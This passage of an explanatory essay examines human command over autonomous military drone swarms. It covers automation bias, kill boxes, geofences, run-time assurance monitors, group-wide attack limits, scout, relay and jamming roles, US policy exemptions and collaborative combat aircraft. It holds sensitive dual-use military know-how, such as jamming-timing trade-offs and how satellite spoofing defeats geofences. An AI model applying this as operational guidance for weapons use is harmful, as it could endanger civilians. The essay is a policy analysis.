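Time pressure also encourages *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. Suppose the software is right about 24 of the 25 targets. An operator who approves everything without looking will finish quickly and be right 96% of the time. The log would look the same as that of a careful operator who missed the one mistake.

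Cummings and Mitchell found a related problem. One version of their software was meant to reduce participants' workload by highlighting periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggesting changes to the schedule. Its suggestions solved one conflict at a time and sometimes created another. In the busier sessions, participants spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones and long queues formed.

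That experiment measured delays, not whether people approve attacks on the wrong targets. An army could measure this by inserting known false targets during training and counting how many the operators reject. Airports similarly add false images of weapons to the X-ray pictures that screeners check. Without such a test, nobody knows how much protection a human approval step offers.

### What is left for the person to decide

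As the number of drones per person rises, people stop making some decisions. One FleetScape pilot said that with fewer drones he could change their routes so that they finished the smaller buildings first. With a large fleet, his priority was "to keep everyone safe", and he had little attention left for strategy. Other pilots relied more on the autopilot and stepped in only when something went wrong. They handed over the choice of route because they ran out of time, not because anyone had told them to.

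The same would happen in the valley. With one drone, the captain can decide where it looks and what it attacks. With eight, the captain might choose among targets but leave the routes to the group controller. With a hundred, the captain could ask for the slopes to be searched and the road watched, and the software would decide how many drones to give each job and which of them to risk. By the tests of command, the software would then be dividing resources and accepting losses, while the captain would still do at least part of the ranking of goals.

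One could reply that human commanders have always worked this way. A company commander doesn't approve every shot by a hundred soldiers, and an army whose commanders tried to would lose. The company commander gives orders to a few platoon leaders, much as the OFFSET commander gave orders to a few sub-swarms. On this view, nobody demands that commanders review every attack by human forces, and dropping that demand for drones brings them into line with ordinary command.

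This is a good argument against treating individual approval as the only acceptable form of control, but a weaker one for trusting the software. A hundred drones with the same recognition software may all mistake a tractor for a launcher at once, whereas a soldier who makes that mistake may be standing next to one who doesn't. A group controller also may not report trouble that the commander never thought to ask about, as a platoon leader will. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the waiting came from problems that the person had not noticed.

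## Limits set before launch: target lists, kill boxes and geofences

A captain who cannot review every attack can still rule some out before the drones take off. The usual limits fall into six kinds.

| Limit | Example in the valley | What the software needs to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved target class | Rocket launchers only | A correct label for each object |
| Named target | The launcher a scout photographed last night | A way to tell that launcher from any other |
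| Area | The slopes, but not the village | The positions of the drone and the target |
| Time window | 05:00 to 05:45 | A correct clock |
| Cap on attacks | Three at most | A count that includes every drone's attacks |
| Required return to a human | Ask before attacking near a house | A radio link, or a rule for when there is none |

People have already found and assessed a named target, whereas a target class covers objects nobody has seen yet, so the software has to work out which objects belong to it.

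Lists can also forbid attacks. *JP 3-09*, the US doctrine for joint fire support, keeps a no-strike list, which would include a hospital, separate from a restricted target list. A bridge that friendly troops will need next week is a legitimate target, but it belongs on the restricted list because attacking it requires extra conditions or approval. A group controller would be barred from attacking the hospital and would usually have to return the decision about the bridge to a human.

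A mission can limit where drones fly without limiting what they attack. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that ten quadcopters once flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. If the claim is accurate, people chose the direction but did not restrict the targets to any class.

### The kill box

A kill box combines an area with a time window. FlyAndWire's *Kill Boxes Part I* (2025), a guide for flight simulator users, quotes the Pentagon's 2014 definition, which begins "a three-dimensional permissive fire support coordination measure". "Permissive" means that a pilot who finds a target in the box can attack without first checking with the artillery and nearby ground units, because planners have settled in advance who may fire into it and who must keep out.

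*Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the first such grids to South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s. In Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and 2003, US forces used "killboxes" mainly as map squares for navigation and for keeping aircraft apart, and a killbox did not imply prior coordination. Software that received a list of kill boxes would need the right meaning of the term built in.

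Even in the stricter sense, a kill box mostly deals with the danger to friendly forces. A pilot inside an open box still has to judge whether a shape on the slope is a launcher and whether the farmhouse beside it is empty. If a group controller replaces the pilot, people have to supply those judgements in another form, such as a target class, a confidence threshold or a rule about houses. A staff that sent drones into a box with no other limits would be treating an agreement among friendly units as permission to attack whatever was there.

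A box's status can also change. FlyAndWire's *Kill Boxes Part III* (2025) lists boxes that are established, on-order (planned, but without a start time) or cancelled, and an established box may be open or closed. A joint US test in 2021 confirmed that staff still had to track these changes by hand. If a box closed after a drone lost contact, the drone would go on treating it as open unless its permission had an expiry time.

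Fillman and DeFore also report that, from 2005, US manuals were written as if digital orders could identify a kill box as a distinct measure. The Air Force's main planning system used an older message format that had no code for it, and reviewers didn't discover this until 2020. Crews had managed with local workarounds, which a group controller could not have invented. The current manual, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, so outsiders cannot check how it deals with uncrewed aircraft.

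### Fences, forbidden options and monitors

A geofence is a virtual boundary that software compares with a drone's position. To check whether the drone is inside, a program can extend an imaginary line outwards from the drone and count how many times the line crosses the boundary. If the number is odd, the drone is inside.

The drone has to start turning before it reaches the fence. A winged drone flying straight at the boundary at 20 metres a second, and banking at 45 degrees, needs about 41 metres to turn parallel to it. A one-second delay adds 20 metres, and the drone's measured position could be off by up to 15 metres, so the software has to start the turn about 76 metres before the boundary.

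A drone outside the village can still release a bomb into it or start an attack run on it, so enforcing the captain's ban requires checking both the drone's position and the target's.

The planner can apply a limit by deleting forbidden options before it scores the rest, which makes the limit a ban rather than a penalty. But the code that deletes them is part of the same large program that engineers modify whenever they improve the planner, and a mistake in an update could remove the ban without anyone noticing.

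*Run-time assurance* guards against such mistakes with a separate monitor. While the planner runs the mission, this much smaller program predicts where the planner's commands will take the drone over the next few seconds. If the predicted path breaks a limit, the monitor hands control to a simple backup that turns the drone away, circles or flies home. Engineers then have to show that the monitor and the backup are reliable, which is far easier than showing that a learned planner is. US F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, the software rolls it upright and pulls up.

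A jet about to hit a mountain should nearly always pull up, but it is harder to find a backup action that is always safe for an armed drone. Circling drains the battery, and flying home may take a live warhead over the convoy. The maker of the Raptor attack drone, quoted in Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true*, says a Raptor destroys itself in the air if it cannot acquire its target, runs low on power or loses its radio link for a prolonged period. This protects people near anything the drone might otherwise hit by mistake. But if jamming cut off all eight of the captain's drones for long enough, the same rule would destroy the whole group and leave the road unwatched.

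### Wrong position, wrong object, old intelligence

An enemy can broadcast false satellite signals that shift a drone's calculated position by 300 metres. The drone could then be over the village while the geofence program places it over the slope and reports no breach. A monitor that uses the same satellite receiver will have the same error. The monitor needs its own source of position, such as a camera that matches the ground to a stored map.

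Plain jamming is easier to detect, and the software can respond by widening its margin. If the possible position error grows from 15 metres to 200, the margin grows from 76 metres to 261, which may leave little room to fly in a narrow valley.

Target positions also contain errors. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a Swedish software company's account of its own field tests, puts the error of a single position estimate at 0.5% to 5%. If those are percentages of the distance, an estimate from a kilometre away could be 50 metres out. The company says averaging many estimates reduced the error to one or two metres.

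How reliably a limit on target classes works depends on the recognition software and on what else is in the area. Suppose the software detects 90% of launchers and mislabels 1% of other vehicles as launchers. In a desert with two launchers and ten other vehicles, it will make on average 1.8 correct detections and 0.1 false ones, so about 5% of its detections will be false. In a valley with two launchers and 200 other vehicles, it will average 1.8 correct detections and 2 false ones, so more than half will be false.

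Recognition also gets worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. He proposes retraining models on fresh data, perhaps several times in a day or operation, and Scaleout says its platform can send the new versions to whole swarms without manual intervention. Retraining may well reduce mistakes, but a captain who approved "launchers" as targets at dawn could by noon be relying on a different model to identify them.

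Outdated intelligence can lead a drone to strike the wrong target even when its sensors work. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Center for Naval Analyses, notes in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that a drone working from onboard data would have nothing else to base a strike decision on, although battlefield conditions change quickly. A launcher photographed by a scout may have left before the drone arrives. If the target file contains only the launcher's coordinates, the drone will attack whatever has parked there since. Requiring the object to match the approved class would help, but only as far as the recognition software is accurate.

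### The Swedish test

In January 2026, at a demonstration in Sweden, a drone searched an area, ranked the possible targets it found and attacked one. The drone was part of a programme led by BAE Systems Bofors to develop a cheap loitering munition (a weapon that circles while it looks for a target). Scaleout supplied the software.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a person started the system by pressing a button. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew there and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds. A pilot stood by to take over. The drone picked the object it struck, but people had already set the mission's parameters, including that type of vehicle as the target to engage.

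*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) states in its headline that the drone "relied on a human-drawn map", but doesn't explain what was on the map. It may have marked a boundary, a search route or known landmarks, and only a boundary would be a geofence. Scaleout's description of its software doesn't mention a geofence, so the test is poor evidence that a geofence worked.

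It is also unclear how the drone would have behaved under jamming. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* claims full autonomy without a continuous radio link, and Tom's Hardware reports that the drone completed the mission without needing communication. But neither says whether anyone cut or jammed the link during the test. They also don't mention civilian vehicles, decoys or a success rate over repeated runs.

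Scaleout's February article describes an Arctic strike demonstration, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. The target types differ, since the article lists launcher, command and radar vehicles but no engineering vehicle. The software scores every detected object with a weighted formula and updates the ranking continuously, so the drone can switch to a higher-scoring target mid-mission without human approval. The company says heavy fog "challenged" the recognition models but doesn't say how many objects they missed or mislabelled.

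Both accounts describe a strike by a single drone. Scaleout calls coordination among several the "logical next step".

### Five permitted attacks on one farm

Limits that work for one drone may not work for eight. Suppose each of the captain's five armed drones may attack only launchers on the slopes, only between 05:00 and 05:45, and only if the chance of harming civilians is at most 10%, but no limit applies to the group as a whole.

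At twenty past five, the first launcher is smoking beside a farmhouse outside the village zone. The group controller cannot confirm that the launcher is destroyed, so it sends a second drone. That explosion makes more smoke, so the controller sends a third, and continues until all five drones have attacked the same spot. Each attack carried a 10% risk of harming somebody, which was within each drone's limits. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one attack harmed somebody is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

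The same thing can happen without an attack. If each of the three drones over the road is allowed to leave it for up to three minutes, all three could leave at once, and checking each drone's log separately would reveal nothing wrong.

Preventing this takes limits that apply to the group:

- A cap on all attacks during the mission.
- A cap on attacks within a given distance and time of one another, such as two within 300 metres in ten minutes.
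- A budget for the combined risk to civilians, from which each attack subtracts.
- A minimum presence, such as one drone over the road at all times.
- A reserve of armed drones that the controller may not use without permission.
- A return to the captain if the group loses more than a set number of drones.

Limits on the group as a whole are harder to enforce than limits on each drone, because whether one drone may attack depends on what the others have done. Suppose the cap is three attacks, and the group has made one when a ridge cuts communication between its two halves, each with two armed drones. Each half still counts two attacks remaining, and if both use them, the group will have made five.

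Engineers can avoid this by giving out three permits before launch and programming each drone to attack only if it holds one. The drones can pass permits to one another while they have contact. If a drone crashes with a permit, the group loses that attack, so a crash leads to too few attacks rather than too many. The rule for the road has no equally simple fix, because a drone that loses contact with the others cannot tell whether one of them is still watching the road. The cautious choice is to keep a particular drone there whatever happens, but that drone then can't do anything else.

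### Does choosing the limits keep command human?

Commanders have long directed subordinates partly by telling them where they may go and what they may attack. An officer who opened a kill box left the pilots to find their own targets but was still considered to be in command. This precedent gives some reason to think that command stays human as long as a person chooses the limits.

But limits mostly rule options out, and they can leave many others open. Requiring at least one drone over the road removes only 256 of the 6,561 ways to divide the captain's eight drones among their three jobs, or about 4%. The restriction is important, but the group controller still chooses among the other 6,305. A commander who added limits until only one plan remained would have done the planning personally.

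The larger difficulty is that the captain chooses the limits before anything has happened. At ten past five, the convoy may break down far short of the valley, so that the launchers no longer justify any risk to the farmhouse. A few minutes later, families may hear the explosions and leave the village for the slopes, where the drones are allowed to attack. The limits set before launch would still permit an attack. A lieutenant would understand that the village was off limits because of the people in it and would hold fire when they moved, but the geofence program has only the village's coordinates.

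If the link works and someone notices the families in time, the captain can change the orders. If the link fails, the group will continue under limits the captain would no longer choose.

Defenders of these systems can point out that artillery and mines raise the same problem. Gunners cannot recall a shell once they have fired it. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2025) describes the coordinated fire line, beyond which guns may fire at any time within a headquarters' boundaries "without additional coordination". Mines can remain active for years after the people who laid them have left.

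The comparison with artillery is a good answer to anyone who demands that a person be able to stop every weapon until impact. It applies less well to a group of drones that hunts for 45 minutes. A shell is typically in the air for about a minute or less, so the situation has little time to change, and the gunner has chosen where to aim it.

The comparison with mines probably helps the critics more than the defenders. Mines also wait for their targets, but they stay where someone put them, while a group of drones can gather around one farmhouse. Most states have also joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, largely because mines keep killing civilians long after they serve a military purpose.

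Drones have one advantage over both because their permission to attack can expire in flight. The captain could set it to last ten minutes, after which the drones would keep searching and watching but would not attack until the captain renewed it. Under US policy, autonomous weapons should have limits in time and area, and a short renewal period would make the time limit much more useful because it would bring a person back to look at the valley as it is now. But an enemy could disarm the whole group by jamming it for ten minutes. A captain who expected heavy jamming would have good reason to set the period at 45 minutes instead, and would then be relying for that long on a judgement made before take-off.

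## Software control of sensing, jamming and radio relay

A captain who expects jamming can use some of the drones to keep the radio working, and others to jam the enemy in return. Suppose the eight drones in the valley now carry different equipment:

- One scout has a camera that can tell a launcher from a lorry several kilometres away.
- Two relays pass messages between the captain and the drones beyond the ridge.
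- One jammer transmits noise that drowns out enemy radios and radars.
- One decoy looks like a larger aircraft on radar and draws fire away from the others.
- Three strike drones carry warheads and have cameras that work only at close range.

Most of these drones will never attack anything, but the strike drones depend on them. Some Ukrainian units reportedly pair scouts with bombers in a similar way. The dependence is even stronger in *Proxifield* (2026), which simulates a rescue at sea. Its "searcher" drones can confirm a survivor only by searching the exact map square where that person is floating. They therefore rely on scouts, whose sightings go out of date as people drift.

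### Changing roles in flight

Software can change a drone's role only within the limits of its equipment. A drone without a warhead cannot become a strike drone, but almost any drone with a suitable radio can become a relay. Some radios do most of their signal processing in software, so the same hardware may be able to relay, listen or transmit noise.

If a relay drone crashes, the group controller identifies which drones have lost contact, then reassigns jobs as it would after any other loss. Only drones with the right equipment and enough battery can replace it, and the controller compares each one's value as a relay with its value in its current job.

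A drone can also perform a second role alongside its first. *Communication-Aware UAV Spatio-Temporal Relay Cooperation and Planning in Complex Urban Environments* (2026) describes studies in which delivery drones add "communication waypoints" to their routes to relay messages along the way.

Role changes can affect attacks in ways the captain might not expect. If a strike drone replaces the lost relay, the group has a third fewer warheads available. If the controller later sends that drone at a launcher, the captain loses contact with everything beyond it, perhaps including another strike drone heading for a target. Designers can prevent this by barring a relay from leaving until another drone has taken over.

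### Sending sensors where they reduce uncertainty most

Search software usually keeps a map with a probability for each place. It can measure its uncertainty about a place with *entropy*:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that a launcher is there. The result, in bits, is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the software is certain either way.

An engineer could have good reasons to program a scout drone either to minimise uncertainty or to maximise the expected number of launchers it finds, but the choice can change where the drone looks. Suppose intelligence gives a 90% chance of a launcher on the west slope and a 50% chance of one on the east slope, and one look at a slope would show for certain whether a launcher is there. Looking west would remove 0.47 bits of uncertainty and looking east would remove 1 bit, so a program that minimises uncertainty would send the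 drone east. A program that maximises the expected number of launchers found would send it west, where it would find 0.9 on average instead of 0.5.

Real cameras also miss some targets. If the camera detects 80% of launchers and never gives a false alarm, a picture of the east slope that shows no launcher lowers the probability that one is there from 50% to 17%. The software may therefore have to send the scout back for another look.

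*Multi-Agent Ergodic Exploration under Smoke-Based, Time-Varying Sensor Visibility Constraints* (2025) compared three ways to search an area. These were always flying to the most uncertain place ("greedy" search), flying back and forth like a lawnmower, and spending time in each area in proportion to the information expected there (*ergodic* search). In wildfire scenarios, ergodic search reduced uncertainty most, and its results varied less than those of greedy search.

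In Thompson sampling, another method, each drone draws a random guess from the probability map and searches there. The drones tend to spread out because their guesses differ, although likely places still attract more of them. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (2026) tested a version in simulation with 5 to 20 drones and a 40% detection probability. The drones found a lost person in about 87% of runs over 1.5 square kilometres, taking 60 to 247 seconds. Over 3.8 square kilometres, they succeeded in about 75–91% of runs, taking 161 to 466 seconds. The researchers have not yet tried it on real drones.

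Scout drones also need a rule for weighting each other's estimates. In *DLW-CI* (2025), a method for finding several sources of a substance in a city, each drone gives another drone's estimate more weight the more that estimate differs from its own. This makes sense when the other drone may have found a second source, but it could be dangerous in a war, because a drone with a false satellite position might send the most unusual estimate in the group.

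### From sensing to movement

What the scouts see can also determine when other vehicles move. Pilipovsky (2026), in *Information-Driven Collaborative Autonomy for Heterogeneous UAV/UGV Teams*, simulated drones scouting ahead of uncrewed ground vehicles. Pilipovsky, who works for the defence company RTX, calculates the probability that a route contains no threats at all, including ones that no drone has detected. In simplified form:

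P(clear) = e^(−λ) × Π_i (1 − r_i)

where λ is the expected number of undetected threats on the route, and r_i is the chance that suspected threat i is real and on the route.

If λ is 0.05 and one shape beside the road has a 10% chance of being a launcher, the route is clear with probability 0.951 × 0.9, or about 86%. The remaining risk is 14%, so vehicles with a 10% limit have to wait. If a drone takes another look and the shape is a rock, the risk falls to about 5% and the vehicles can go. If the drone looks somewhere else, they may stay where they are, so an unarmed drone's flight path can determine whether the vehicles move.

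### Keeping the network connected

Relays must be close enough together for their radios to reach each other. If the far slope is eight kilometres from the captain and each radio reaches three, a message needs three hops and therefore two relays. Hills and buildings can also block the signal between two drones that are within range. In *Multi-UAV Deployment in Obstacle-Cluttered Environments with LOS Connectivity*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) first search for a layout that needs few drones, then control the drones' movement so that they keep a chain of clear sight lines as they move.

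The layout with the fewest drones is also fragile. If each of the captain's two relays has a 10% chance of being lost, the chain has an 81% chance of surviving. With a second, independent chain, the chance that at least one survives would rise to 96%, but this would take two more drones. If the captain used strike drones for this, the group would have only one warhead left.

*Optimization of Flying Ad Hoc Network Topology and Collaborative Path Planning* (2025) proposes a network in which every drone must keep a minimum number of neighbours. When the researchers disconnected each drone in turn, their network kept more of the others connected than three alternatives did. Methods that minimised connection costs left some drones with only one neighbour. The researchers also flew their system over Wanghai Mountain in Tianjin, China.

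Relay drones under jamming have to balance their distance from the jammers against their distance from the people they serve on the ground. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks*, trained drones by trial and error to limit interference from the jammers while keeping good links to those people. The loss of one link can cascade into a loss of communication across the whole network, according to *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025).

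### Nine drones over a test range

*Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs* (McManus, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports flights with up to nine real drones. The US Air Force Research Laboratory paid for part of the work. Each drone carried about four kilograms of radio and computing equipment, and its battery lasted about 15 minutes.

In one experiment, a learning program on each drone tried different levels of amplification for incoming radio signals and favoured those that gave high data rates. In one flight, it had settled on 60 decibels after 25 rounds. In another, the programs at the two ends of a link favoured 45 and 40 decibels, but neither had ruled out the poor levels when the flight ended. Results also differed between two trials less than 15 minutes apart, with the program settling on a level in only one of them.

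The researchers then estimated the distance to a source of interference offline, from recorded flight data. They used measurements the radio already made, such as its error rate. At the larger site, the estimates were most accurate at 80 metres and least certain at 40. A distance from one drone only places the source somewhere on a circle, so a group would need about three drones to locate it on flat ground.

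The results are modest, but they come from flight tests with real radios, which most work on this subject lacks. They suggest that software can tune a group's radio links in flight, but may not find good settings before the drones' batteries run out.

### When to jam

The noise used to jam an enemy radar can also block friendly drones' radio links. In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer one kilometre from the radar and three from the nearest friendly drone delivers nine times as much power to the radar as to the drone. Flying the jammer closer to the radar reduces the harm to friendly radio but puts the jammer in more danger.

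Timing matters as much as position. Suppose a strike drone will be in view of an air-defence radar for its final minute. A planner awards 10 points if the drone survives to hit its target and subtracts points for the time friendly radio is down.

| Jamming | Chance the drone survives | Score if radio is worth 1 point per 10 seconds | Score if it is worth 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4 | 4 |
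| Last 20 seconds | 70% | 5 | 6.6 |
| Whole minute | 80% | 2 | 6.8 |

The best plan changes from 20 seconds of jamming to 60 seconds when the value assigned to radio contact drops below 0.25 points. Whoever sets that value also determines how long the captain will be unable to call off the strike. Even the shorter plan cuts the link during the last 20 seconds, when the drone's close-range camera might first show a family beside the radar.

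In McManus and colleagues' tests, intermittent interference in a narrow band disrupted their network most, so a jammer may not have to transmit continuously. Jamming in short bursts could leave gaps for friendly messages, although this would depend on the enemy's equipment.

When there are several jammers, the software also has to divide them among targets. *A Dynamic UAVs Cooperative Suppressive Jamming Method* (2025) assigns drones and bandwidth together against a network of radars, using a formula that scores the jamming's effect. People could approve such a plan beforehand, but some jamming has to start too quickly for a person to time it. *A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026) describes reactive jammers, which start transmitting only after the other side does.

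### Sending the only scout east

In the two-slopes example, a group controller that minimises uncertainty sends the only scout east, where the scout finds a launcher. The captain checks the picture and approves an attack.

Another launcher is on the west slope, closer to the road, and the captain would have attacked it first. The screen never shows a request to attack it, because the only drone that could have identified it from a distance went the other way. The captain makes every decision to use force, but the controller has already determined which targets the group can find.

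The scout's route also affects what the captain knows about civilians. If the scout spends its time looking for launchers, nobody may have checked for civilians in the farmhouse next to the launcher it found. The decoy can influence targeting even more directly. If the controller sends it past a hidden gun and the crew fires, the crew reveals its position and becomes a target. On another route, the decoy might have exposed a different gun or none.

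Sending a scout is part of running a force, but it is not an attack, because the scout destroys nothing and the captain can still refuse to strike. Human staffs make the same kind of decision when they divide scarce reconnaissance aircraft among areas. Under the five tests of command, the controller has divided resources among tasks, and with only one scout it has effectively ranked the east slope above the west.

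Official assurances about targeting can leave this out. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes a Pentagon official who said the Pentagon's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That would be literally true of the controller in this example. The same report says that, in the revised US targeting doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", which would leave people less time to ask which areas the sensors had not covered.

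### The US exemption for non-lethal force

US policy restricts some of these functions less than attacks. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Systems that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets", meaning force that acts on equipment without striking it, are exempt from that senior review but still need ordinary approval. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, which seems to exclude scout and relay drones.

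It is not clear whether jammers qualify for the exemption. The Department of Defense's 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, but the 2023 version dropped those words. Both versions require exempt uses of force to follow a separate directive on non-lethal weapons. The 2013 text of that directive does not apply to electronic warfare, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives*. The answer may also change, because US officials were still revising the 2023 directive in September 2026, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*.

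If jamming does qualify, the exemption is easiest to defend when the jammer silences an enemy radio for ten minutes, nobody attacks, and the radio works again afterwards. Even then, someone could die if a village ambulance used the same frequency.

The arrangement is still defensible if the controller jams a radar and then prompts the captain to decide whether to strike. The jamming has made the attack easier, but the captain can refuse.

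The exemption makes much less sense if the captain approved the radar as a target before launch and the controller starts the attack as soon as the jamming takes effect. Choosing when to jam is then the same as choosing when to attack. The jamming may also block an order to call off the attack.

A system designed to carry out the whole sequence would apply lethal force, so it should not qualify. But the armed forces could buy a jammer and a strike drone separately, then connect them with a group controller. The jammer might not have gone through senior review because its own effects were non-lethal. Whether the connected group counts as one weapon system is a further legal question. A better criterion for review would be whether the jamming can start a strike without another human decision.

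### Should software get these decisions first?

There is a good case for letting software make support decisions before any others, since people can usually undo them. A controller can recall a scout, move a relay or switch off a jammer, but cannot undo an explosion. Support decisions are also numerous, and a captain who approved every relay change would have less attention for strikes. Armed forces could also learn how reliable the software is from mistakes that mostly waste time and battery power.

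This argument is convincing for routine choices, such as which drone relays a message or which strip to search next when several scouts are available, but weaker when time is short. If the captain's scout is five kilometres away and flies at 20 metres a second, it needs more than four minutes to return, and the convoy arrives in fifteen minutes. Somebody also has to notice the mistake first, which is difficult when its only effect so far is that a launcher has gone undetected.

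The captain could leave most of this work to the software but still decide where to send the last scout, whether a relay may attack, and whether jamming may begin a strike. The screen could also shade unsearched parts of the valley, so that before approving the attack in the east, the captain would see that no drone had searched the west.

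## Collaborative combat aircraft and the pilot who directs them

Like the captain, fighter pilots will soon have to choose which decisions to leave to software, but they will do so while flying their own aircraft. Collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets designed to fly with crewed fighters and take tasks from them. The US Air Force is buying two types, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. The prototypes are the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.

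Collaborative combat aircraft will at first be used mainly for air-to-air combat, according to Trevithick's *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026). They will also extend the reach of the crewed fighters' sensors. The Air Force calls them "attritable", meaning cheap enough to risk in combat, as SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* explains.

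### Software sold separately

The U.S. Air Force can buy a CCA from one company and its mission autonomy from another. It calls this "software sold separately" in its June 2026 announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

The mission software sits above each jet's flight software, as it did on the captain's drones. A Vengeance and a Fury must move their control surfaces differently to make the same turn, but the mission software needs only a few figures for each jet, such as how tightly it can turn.

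For this to work with any supplier, both layers have to exchange data in an agreed form. The Air Force owns the rules for that exchange, called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which set out the parts of the system and what passes between them. If Anduril owned the rules, it could make a competitor's software difficult to run on the Fury. Every supplier of CCA mission software must comply with A-GRA.

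The Air Force announced in February 2026 that it had validated this approach, according to Edwards Air Force Base. That month a YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, mission software from RTX's Collins Aerospace. A YFQ-44A switched mission software in flight, from Shield AI's Hivemind to Anduril's own Lattice. The accounts of both flights come from organisations that built or are buying the systems.

The change in mid-air is good evidence that the interface works, but weaker evidence that one program can take over a half-finished fight from another. If a pilot had cleared Hivemind to attack a particular aircraft, Lattice would need to either receive that clearance and any limits on it or treat it as cancelled. Cancelling it would be safer, but the pilot would have to be told.

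A common interface also standardises the form of an order but not how a program carries it out. Given the same patrol area, one program might leave it to chase an intruder while another stayed inside. Both would comply with the interface, but a pilot who had trained with one could be badly surprised by the other.

### What the Air Force has bought so far

General Atomics and Anduril won production contracts for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) in June 2026. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade. In September it set a goal of at least 500 by 2032, which *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) describes as an increase from its earlier plans. The Air Force eventually wants about 1,000.

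The fiscal year 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for procurement and $150 million for advance procurement, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which summarises a Defense News report, reports another $1.37 billion for research and development.

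As of early December, the Air Force had not announced its main software supplier. Six companies hold contracts that let them compete for six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month contests, after which the Air Force plans to choose a primary provider by summer 2027. In late September, Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter purchases, said the service was "getting close to our mission autonomy down select", according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

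The aircraft are still being tested. A Vengeance went to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September for further evaluation. Both types were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December, and the Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release only limited details afterwards.

### Orders from the cockpit

Before CCAs were ready, the Air Force practised with other drones. In July 2025 it reported that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, jet drones made by Kratos.

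General Atomics then used its older MQ-20 Avenger as a stand-in. On 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct one over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025), which relies on the company's press release. In a second test, which General Atomics announced in February 2026, the pilot told the MQ-20 to manoeuvre, change its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and carry out simulated attacks. This list, from The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026), is the most specific one available of what a pilot orders.

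The listed commands leave very different amounts to the software. A new waypoint has one correct result, but a combat air patrol means guarding an area, so the aircraft has to choose where to fly within it and when to turn towards an intruder. David Alexander, who heads General Atomics' aircraft business, said the software used the drone's own sensors "to make independent decisions", but didn't specify which decisions.

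An F-22 pilot first controlled an actual CCA in early October 2026. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the pilot acted as a "quarterback", giving a YFQ-44A high-level directives that its software interpreted and carried out in real time. The flight involved one CCA and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Trevithick (2026) notes in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* that F-22s are to be the first fighters to direct CCAs from the air.

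Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports Shield AI's claim that its Hivemind software has carried out directives from an F-22 pilot in the CCA programme. ExecutiveGov doesn't name the software, but the dates suggest that both reports describe the same flight. If so, an Air Force pilot in a Lockheed-built fighter directed an Anduril aircraft through Shield AI's software.

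On 26 October several CCAs, again using Hivemind, flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes this as the first such flight. The flight matters more for the question of command than the single-drone flights, because software that coordinates several aircraft may also decide which of them attacks and which takes the risk. According to UA.News, Shield AI did not disclose the number or type of aircraft.

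### From an order to a missile

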